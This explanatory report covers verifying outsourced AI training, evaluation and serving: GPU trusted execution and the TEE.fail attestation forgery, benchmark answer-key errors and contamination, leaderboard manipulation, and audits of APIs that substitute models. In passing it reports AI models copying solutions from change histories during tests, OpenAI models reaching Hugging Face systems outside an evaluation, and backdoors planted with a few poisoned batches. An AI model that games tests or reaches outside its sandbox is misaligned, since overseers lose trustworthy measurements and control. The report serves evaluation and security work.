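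1. The processor starts the virtual machine in encrypted memory and hashes the software as it loads.
2. The card starts up and runs only firmware (its built-in software) that Nvidia has signed. Nvidia burned a secret key into the card at the factory. The card combines this secret with hashes of its firmware to make another key for signing reports.
3. The virtual machine and the card agree on a shared secret and use it to encrypt their traffic, because the owner could tamper with the connection between them.
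4. A checking program in the virtual machine collects the card's certificates, which form a chain of five ending at Nvidia. It uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, so a tampered driver can't substitute a false one. It also asks an Nvidia server whether any certificate has been revoked.
5. The card sends a signed report containing hashes of its firmware and settings. The program compares them with reference values from another Nvidia server. If they all match, the card can start work.
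6. The processor signs the hash from step 1. The company, in its own office, checks that the signature leads back to Intel and that the hash is the one it expected.

The hash in step 6 covers the checking program, so the company can tell that a genuine program checked the card. If someone can forge Intel's signature, the company can no longer rely on that check either.

The company's program could also hash the finished weights and have the processor sign that hash. This would tie the weights to the code and data used to produce them, as a zero-knowledge proof of training would. But the measurement covers only the software as it loaded, so it would not change if an intruder later exploited a flaw in the program to take control.

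The client now relies on several parties in place of the owner's word.

| Party | What the client relies on it for |
|---|---|
| Intel or AMD | A sound processor and signing keys that stay secret |
| Nvidia | A sound card, honest firmware and correct answers from its servers |
| Authors of the software in the virtual machine | No flaw that lets an intruder take control |
| The cloud company, on some services | Start-up software that the client can't fully check |
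| Anyone who can touch the machine | Leaving the hardware alone |

Much of this is hard for outsiders to inspect. Gu, Valdez and colleagues tested an H100, from the generation before Blackwell, and found that it encrypted the contents of commands but left some control information exposed. The owner's software might use that information to reorder, repeat or drop commands. They couldn't assess the data path used by CUDA, Nvidia's main programming system, because key parts of that path are closed. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

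Clients may still have to trust the cloud company because it often supplies the software that starts the virtual machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an undated essay by someone at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, compares how the large clouds handle this software. Google publishes a runnable copy but not the source code. Microsoft publishes source code, but clients can't confirm that it matches what is running.

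### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how confidential computing affects performance on a server with eight Nvidia B200 cards. They ran each job with the protection on and off, using the same cards and disks. They mostly tested serving, but also tested training.

| Workload | Cost of protection |
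|---|---|
| Serving on one card, unmodified software | 34–39% fewer tokens per second |
| Serving on one card, modified software | About 1% fewer, 6.5% at worst |
| Serving a model with 229 billion weights on four cards | 1.5% fewer |
| Serving the same model on eight cards | About 3% fewer |
| Serving the same model on eight cards, short answers | 14% fewer |
| Training a model with 41 billion weights on eight cards, 16-bit | 13% more time |
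| Training the same model on eight cards, 8-bit | 24% more time |
| Training another design with about 43 billion weights on eight cards | 11% more time |

The protection hardly slows calculations inside a card. Almost all the slowdown comes from encrypting what goes in and out. Each command from the processor to a card takes about 12 microseconds longer. One model needed about 185 commands for each step of generating text, which adds 185 × 12 ≈ 2,200 microseconds per step, close to the measured delay of 2,280. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling the commands together.

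Training slows down more because the cards constantly exchange results, and the hardware encrypts that traffic too. Asad and Grunseid think this slowdown comes from the hardware and that better software can't remove it. Even so, 13% more running time would add only $6,500 to the veterinary company's $50,000 job, if the provider charged the same hourly rate. Using Verde with two providers would cost about $165,000 in total, based on the earlier estimate of 3.3 times the cost of an ordinary run.

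The measurements don't include attestation, start-up time or training spread across several servers. With the protection on, a card can't exchange data directly with the network, so traffic between servers takes a slower route through the processors. A laboratory that trains on hundreds of servers therefore can't assume an overhead of 13%. Both researchers give their affiliation as Confidential.ai, and the outside result they cite to show that serving has low overhead comes from Nvidia, which sells the cards.

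### False attestations for under $1,000

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed an attack called *TEE.fail*, which they later presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They report that someone with physical access to a server can carry it out with second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

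The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They could use these keys to sign a false attestation for any software, including software running without protection. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. The poster doesn't report that they extracted AMD's attestation keys.

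The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation while running unprotected workloads, partly by presenting a report from a card in a different computer as if it came from their own card. They didn't need to extract a key from the card. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that Nvidia's protection depends on the processor's protected virtual machine, so a false attestation for the processor also undermines the card's attestation.

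In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and its Xeon 6 as affected. The Blackwell measurements used a server with a Xeon 6, so the low overheads in the table are for a kind of system that this attack affects.

Intel's announcement says that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope despite the research. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to guard against physical access.

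The makers' position is reasonable for a data centre with guards and locked rooms, where they expect these processors to run. But it leaves the operator responsible for keeping attackers away from the hardware, and many clients use TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator. Experts also describe the threat model differently. Gu, Valdez and colleagues include attackers with physical access and exclude only sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's packaging to probe inside.

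### Renting from an unknown owner

A TEE still gives a client of a large cloud company useful protection, because it makes interference harder for other customers, remote intruders and administrators who can't enter the server room. To use TEE.fail, an outsider would have to get past the building's security, and an employee would risk being noticed.

None of these obstacles applies to an unknown owner with a server in a garage. The $1,000 cost of equipment wouldn't deter the provider in the earlier example who stood to gain $1 million from a backdoor. The lazy provider who saves $10,000 by stopping early could also profit, if it had the skill, and could use the extracted key to deceive later clients. An attestation from such a machine therefore offers little protection against an owner who is prepared to cheat.

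The client may not know that the owner is a stranger. According to the Ritual essay, an attestation from Google's cloud doesn't show that the machine is in a Google building, because someone could run Google's published start-up software on a server at home and get an attestation that looks the same. Microsoft's cloud, by contrast, signs a statement that a virtual machine is running on Microsoft's cloud.

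Using several owners helps a client who mainly cares about getting the right result. Suppose the veterinary company gives the same job to three owners, each with an independent 90% chance of being honest. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest, and that owner's result would expose a false one, provided honest runs match exactly. But if the job contains clinics' private case records, all three owners must be honest to keep them secret, and the chance of that is only 0.9³, or about 73%.

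### What has changed since

Chip makers do repair other flaws in TEEs. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* covers one that an administrator could exploit without touching the hardware, and lists fixes that AMD has released or plans to release. For another flaw, AMD lets clients check through attestation that a machine has the fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes, dated December 2025, for a flaw that can only be exploited with physical access, although AMD considers the flaw outside the threat model.

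TEE.fail is harder to fix because the weakness is in the processor's memory encryption. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change this with a software update, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. They suggest that clients check a machine's location or accept only specific processors known to be in secure places.

Intel is working on a way to identify a machine's owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026), a draft standard, describes a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, has announced the first version of a tool for producing these statements, which so far only extracts the machines' identity numbers. Proof of Cloud, a separate project, has people verify that a particular machine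 is under a particular provider's control. The Ritual essay describes the project as early-stage and notes that checking every processor in person doesn't scale.

Both schemes would let the client identify the owner of the machine it is renting, which is useful only if the client has some reason to trust that owner. They also wouldn't stop a dishonest employee of a reputable company from extracting a key from one of its machines.

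### A trusted processor that checks ordinary cards

Many clients can't yet rent the newest cards. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* that Nvidia's H100 and H200 support TEEs, but that using them slows training substantially, and that older cards such as the A100 don't support them. Their September 2026 design keeps the heavy calculations on ordinary cards and has a TEE in the server's main processor check a random sample of the work.

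The system is meant to certify differential privacy, a guarantee that no single record has much effect on the finished model. At each training step, the program limits the size of every record's gradient, adds the gradients together and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company might secretly leave it out and still claim to protect people's records.

In the mixed design, the card calculates the gradients, limits their size and adds them up. The TEE chooses the random numbers, adds the noise and updates the weights, so the company can't skip those parts. The TEE also repeats the card's calculations at randomly chosen steps. Rounding normally causes small differences between the two results, but the TEE keeps a running total of them, which limits how much a cheat can hide in many small changes.

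On language models, this took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than private training on ordinary cards with no checks. Running all the training in the main processor's TEE took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. Ge and colleagues put the overhead of the best zero-knowledge proofs for this task at more than 1,000 times, even for models with only 10 million weights.

Because the checks are random, they can miss rare cheating. If the TEE checked 5% of the steps, it would have a 92% chance of catching a company that substantially altered 50 steps, but only a 19% chance if the company altered four. Ge and colleagues therefore tested how much a company could gain from a few altered steps. In their attacks, the company trained a second model without privacy protection and used false gradients to steer the official model towards it. With fewer than 50 altered steps, which was less than 1% of the run on language models,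 the attacks improved accuracy little or not at all. They also did not measurably increase how much the model revealed about whose records it had trained on.

These results don't show that the design would stop a backdoor, because the attacks aimed to improve accuracy. Souly and colleagues needed only four fully poisoned batches to plant a backdoor in ordinary training. Limiting gradients and adding noise might make a backdoor harder to plant, but Ge and colleagues don't claim to rule out every attack that uses only a few steps.

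The certificate also depends on Intel's or AMD's TEE. A company that wants to skip adding the noise may own the server, and TEE.fail shows that the owner of an Intel server can forge its attestations. A regulator would have more reason to accept the certificate if the company had to train its model in someone else's data centre.

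## Can an evaluation be trusted when its data or servers are outside?

False records in a test set mislead everyone who relies on a model's score, even though they don't change the model itself as false training records do. If a veterinary benchmark's answer key gives the wrong dose for a drug, every model that gives the right dose loses a mark, and a clinic that chooses by score may buy the worse model.

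Test errors are easy to repair once someone finds them. The benchmark's owner can correct the answer key and re-mark saved answers in minutes, whereas removing a false dose that a model has learned may require retraining it. But the people best placed to find test errors usually built the benchmark or sell the models it measures.

### Wrong answers in the key

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a description of a fault, and must write a fix without seeing the tests that will check it. OpenAI made the set in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keep the sound ones.

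OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the flawed problems, the tests are too strict. For example, one set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests check for features that the description leaves out.

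The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which o3 often failed. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the whole set. An audit that starts from failures is also unlikely to find tests that accept a bad fix.

To see what flawed questions do to a score, let e be their share of the test. If a model gets credit for a share a of the sound questions and a share w of the flawed ones, then

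score = (1 − e)a + ew

A model that never gets credit for a flawed question can score at most 1 − e, where e is the share of questions that are flawed. For SWE-bench Verified, this maximum is 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so the leading model may have been close to the maximum even though it appeared to fail almost one problem in five.

Flawed questions can also produce the wrong ranking of models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible, and suspected that it had memorized them during training. The table compares two invented models, one of which has the same advantage.

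| Model | Sound problems solved (of 418) | Flawed problems solved (of 82) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better programmer | 376 | 0 | 75.2% |
| Better memory | 355 | 31 | 77.2% |

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the results. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a second review, engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

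These figures imply that broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. A model with a pass rate of 80.3% passed 587 tasks. Only 482 tasks were not on the engineers' list of broken ones, so the model must have passed at least 105 that were on it. Some of those had lenient tests that let incomplete fixes through. This was the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks in the benchmark, or about 69. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with other faults, such as overly strict tests or missing instructions. The model may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the original fix, or the engineers may have judged those tasks too harshly.

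*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the entire benchmark, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's two reviews found higher rates of faulty tasks, but these fall to 23% and 25% when tasks whose main fault was lenient tests are not counted. The auditor reported the problems to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

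Mathematics benchmarks have had similar trouble. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard original problems that expert mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after people had checked the results, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* put the share with errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

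If every one of those errors had caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a model able to solve 87% of the problems would have scored only about 50%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed much the same. This is likely when errors are unrelated to which model is answering, because they reduce every gap in the same proportion. A 10-point lead would shrink to 5.8 points. The ranking stays the same on average, but chance can more easily reverse a small lead.

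OpenAI and Epoch AI both found fault with benchmarks they had made themselves, and their findings are more credible because the errors embarrass them. But OpenAI also sells models that the coding benchmarks measure, so it has an interest in showing that its models failed because the tests were bad. Its audit of SWE-bench Pro was more balanced, because it also counted tests that were too lenient. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but the correction did not obviously favour it, since a model from its competitor Anthropic held the top score on the corrected version in June.

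### Answers that leak

Benchmark contamination can happen without anyone cheating. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, and developers train models on public code, so a model may have seen the official fix long before the test. If it remembers the answers to a share c of the questions and would get a share a of the rest right, its score is

c + (1 − c)a

A model that deserves 60% would score 68% if it remembered a fifth of the answers.

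A supplier could also contaminate a model on purpose. If the veterinary company set its contractor's pay using data valuation based on a public benchmark, the contractor could earn more by slipping benchmark questions into the 20,000 answers. The company can search each delivery for the exact questions, but reworded copies are harder to find.

Someone without access to the training data can try to make the model recite the test. In its 2026 audit, OpenAI automated this with GPT-5. For each problem in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 received the description, the official fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get another model to produce details it hadn't been given. A judge model rated how much the other model revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away the answer in its questions.

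OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash in this way, and all three reproduced the official fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's ID number alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

Such recitation shows that a model has seen a problem, but not how much this raised its score. Failure to recite doesn't prove that the model hasn't seen the problem, since another prompt might have worked. OpenAI found one case where the benefit was visible. The tests for a problem required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem's description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

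An evaluator can estimate the size of the advantage by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing scores. With 500 old and 500 new questions, the model that scored 68% with the help of memory should score about 60% on the new ones. Chance alone could produce a gap of up to about six points, so this eight-point gap would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. The method works only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to ensure.

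To prevent leaks, OpenAI recommends putting benchmarks behind a password and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find and remove any page containing it. The canary string protects the test only if developers search for it and everyone who copies the questions copies the string too.

Models can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 report by METR and Redwood Research on a July incident in which OpenAI models under test reached systems at Hugging Face, outside the evaluation.

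### Private tests and their owners

Keeping the questions private stops crawlers from collecting them. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. But outsiders who might notice mistakes can't check private questions. FrontierMath's errors lasted about 19 months, from its announcement in November 2024 to the correction in June 2026. Publishing a test lets suspicious outsiders check it, as the LessWrong auditor did, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it properly. The errors in SWE-bench Verified lasted about 18 months even though the test was public.

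A private test also requires everyone to trust whoever holds the questions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI could see all of these problems and the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the set and publish the results. But it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems and solutions to anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors are tested on problems that OpenAI has seen and they haven't.

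Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it only around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organisation should have pushed harder for openness from the start.

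It is unknown whether OpenAI gained anything from its access. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* asked for a public statement of exactly how OpenAI had used the data, and for a written agreement instead of a verbal one, because breaking a written agreement would carry a greater legal risk. A commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* complained that OpenAI had reported a score of 32% where Epoch AI reported 11%. A model's score can depend heavily on how much time it gets and which tools it can use, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers, though it looks suspicious.

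The 50 problems with hidden solutions are a sensible check, because a model trained on the other 250 solutions should do better on those problems than on the 50. But with only 50 problems, chance could produce a gap of up to 14 points between the two groups for a model that scores around 30%, so this check would miss a modest advantage. OpenAI can also see the 50 problem statements, and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

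The veterinary company could have its own vet write a test of 300 questions, which no crawler would have collected. That is enough to measure a score near 80% to within about 4.5 points. But if the company tests models on other people's servers, it has to send the questions to those servers, and their owners can keep a copy. It should therefore save some questions for its final choice of model and avoid reusing any it has already sent.

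### Votes from the public

Some leaderboards have no answer key. A visitor types a question, reads two answers from unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, usually with the same formula used to train reward models on pairs of answers. This avoids leaked answers because the questions are always new, but the ratings depend on votes from strangers.

A few dishonest votes can matter when models are close. Suppose model A has won 5,200 of its 10,000 comparisons and model B 5,100 of its 10,000. If B's supporters add only wins, they need k extra votes such that

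(5,100 + k) / (10,000 + k) > 0.52

which gives k = 209, or about 2% of B's votes. The supporters have to recognise B's answers to do this. If the site shows two models at random out of 100, B appears in one comparison in 50, so they would have to sit through about 10,000 comparisons. A program could do this easily unless the site limits how often each visitor can vote.

Hiding the models' names is a weak defence against manipulation of voting leaderboards. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Huang, Nasr and others, who found that asking a model questions such as "Who are you?" was an effective way to identify it. A site can discard votes that follow such questions, or instruct the model to give a false name. But models also differ in style, and Cai and colleagues mention earlier research in which a classifier told different companies' models apart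 about 98% of the time from ordinary answers alone. An attacker could train a similar classifier to identify models without asking suspicious questions.

Developers can mislead readers of a leaderboard without casting any votes, by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose a company privately enters ten equally good versions and each gets 2,000 votes. Each version's measured win rate will typically be off by about 1.1 percentage points by chance, and the best of the ten will on average look 1.7 points better than it is. That is more than the one-point gap between A and B in the example above. A site can prevent this by publishing every result, or by discarding the votes a company used to choose its best version and collecting new ones.

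### Servers that name one model and run another

Many people use a model through an API, which lets their program send text to somebody else's server and get an answer back. They choose a model by name and pay the price for that model. The server's owner could save money by running a smaller model, or by quantizing the chosen one, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Anyone who tests a model through such a server is therefore measuring whatever the server runs, which may not be the model they chose.

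This has probably affected published research. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. People use them because they are cheaper or because the official service isn't available in their country. The paper found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of which had been accepted by conferences or journals. Fifteen of the 17 services were run by individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves.

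The researchers then compared three popular reselling services with the official ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. The researchers also used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. They tested 24 endpoints, each a single model offered by a single service, and 11 failed. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence, not proof, because fingerprinting is probabilistic, and they don't extend the result to the 14 services they didn't test.

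For models with public weights, a customer can run the real model and compare. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a standard statistical question: do two sets of samples come from the same distribution? The customer sends each prompt several times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and counts how many positions in two answers contain the same token. If k(x, y) is that count, the difference between the API and the copy is

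average k(API, API) + average k(copy, copy) − 2 × average k(API, copy)

If the API and the customer's copy run the same model, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Suppose two API answers match in 22 places on average, two answers from the copy match in 20, and one answer from each matches in only 15. The result is then 22 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 12. To check whether chance could explain this, the customer pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups, and repeats the calculation. The customer does this many times and counts how often the result is at least 12.

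Gao and colleagues' test detected a range of alterations with a median power of 77.4%, using about ten samples per prompt. (Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference.) In the summer of 2024 they ran it on 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, and 11 served different distributions from the weights Meta had released. Differences in how a provider runs the same model can also change its answers, so these results don't prove that any provider was cheating.

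Cai and colleagues tried several ways of catching a provider who wants to avoid detection, and most of them failed:

- They trained classifiers to tell a quantized model's text from the original's. Accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing.
- They compared benchmark scores. On a general knowledge test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% when quantized.
- They asked models for their size and precision, and got a reliable answer less than 5% of the time.
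- They ran models with the randomness switched off, so that the same model should always write the same text. The answers from API services never exactly matched those from their own copies in 100 queries, because of small differences in hardware and software.

The test from Gao and colleagues was also unreliable, detecting quantization in smaller models less than 20% of the time. For larger models, it was no better than chance when the provider substituted the quantized version for only a fifth of the requests. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model, so a customer should test with questions that look like its normal traffic.

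Cai and colleagues got the clearest signal from log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token. Even these vary a little between machines, and a provider can defeat the method by withholding them. Four of the eleven providers the researchers surveyed in March 2025 didn't supply them.

### Allowing for honest differences

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, proposed a test that allows for the many honest ways to run a model. A provider may change the temperature (a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words), penalise repeated words, or add its own instructions to every request. These changes affect all the answers, whereas secretly substituting another model for one request in ten affects only that tenth of the answers.

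The customer gives each answer a score for how surprising the claimed model finds it:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives to token t, Hₜ is the value of sₜ to expect on average if that model had written the token, and σₜ² is its variance. The audit then works as follows:

1. Send 200 ordinary prompts to the API and score the answers with a trusted copy of the model.
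2. Find the temperature at which the 200 scores add up to about zero. This cancels most of the changes that affect every answer.
3. Count the answers that still score above 3.
4. Compare the count with a limit, which the customer sets beforehand by running the genuine model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and choosing a limit that none of them exceeds more than 5% of the time.

When the audit tests Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on 200 short answers, it raises an alarm only if at least eight look odd. If a provider uses another model for 10% of requests, about 20 of the 200 answers come from that model.

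Mei and colleagues tested this on 26 endpoints they considered honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. They had no known cheats to test, so they mixed in real answers from other models. The table shows how often the audit caught a provider who replaced 10% of the requests.

| Claimed model | Model that replaced it | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous version, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
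| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous version, from Qwen's developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Smaller model in the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Cheaper model in the same family | 89% | 100% |

Audits easily catch an unrelated model but often miss the previous version of the same model. Doubling the number of prompts to 400 raised one detection rate from 33% to 62% but left another at 0%. One audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics processor, so a customer could easily repeat it.

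Mei and colleagues gave their versions of two older tests, including the one from Gao and colleagues, the same allowance for honest differences, and neither detected any of the 10% substitutions. This suggests that the older tests detect any departure from a single reference set-up, and that allowing for honest departures leaves too little signal to detect substitutions. It's also a reason for caution about the 11 endpoints from 2024. But Mei and colleagues have a rival method, and they had to adapt the older tests to make the comparison.

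The new audit has limits too. It isn't meant to catch quantization, because some legitimate configurations use quantized weights. Endpoints that used only four bits per weight passed almost every audit of short answers. But one provider was flagged in 79% of audits of short answers and 99% of audits of long ones, even though it openly adds its own instructions to requests. The customer also needs the claimed model's weights, so the audit can't check a reseller of GPT-5 or Gemini.

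A passed audit covers only the period when it ran, and a provider can switch models the next day. The veterinary company could keep sending audit prompts, spread through its normal traffic, to make switching riskier for the provider. A cooperative provider could supply fingerprints such as TOPLOC's, or run the model in secure hardware and use attestation to show which weights it loaded.
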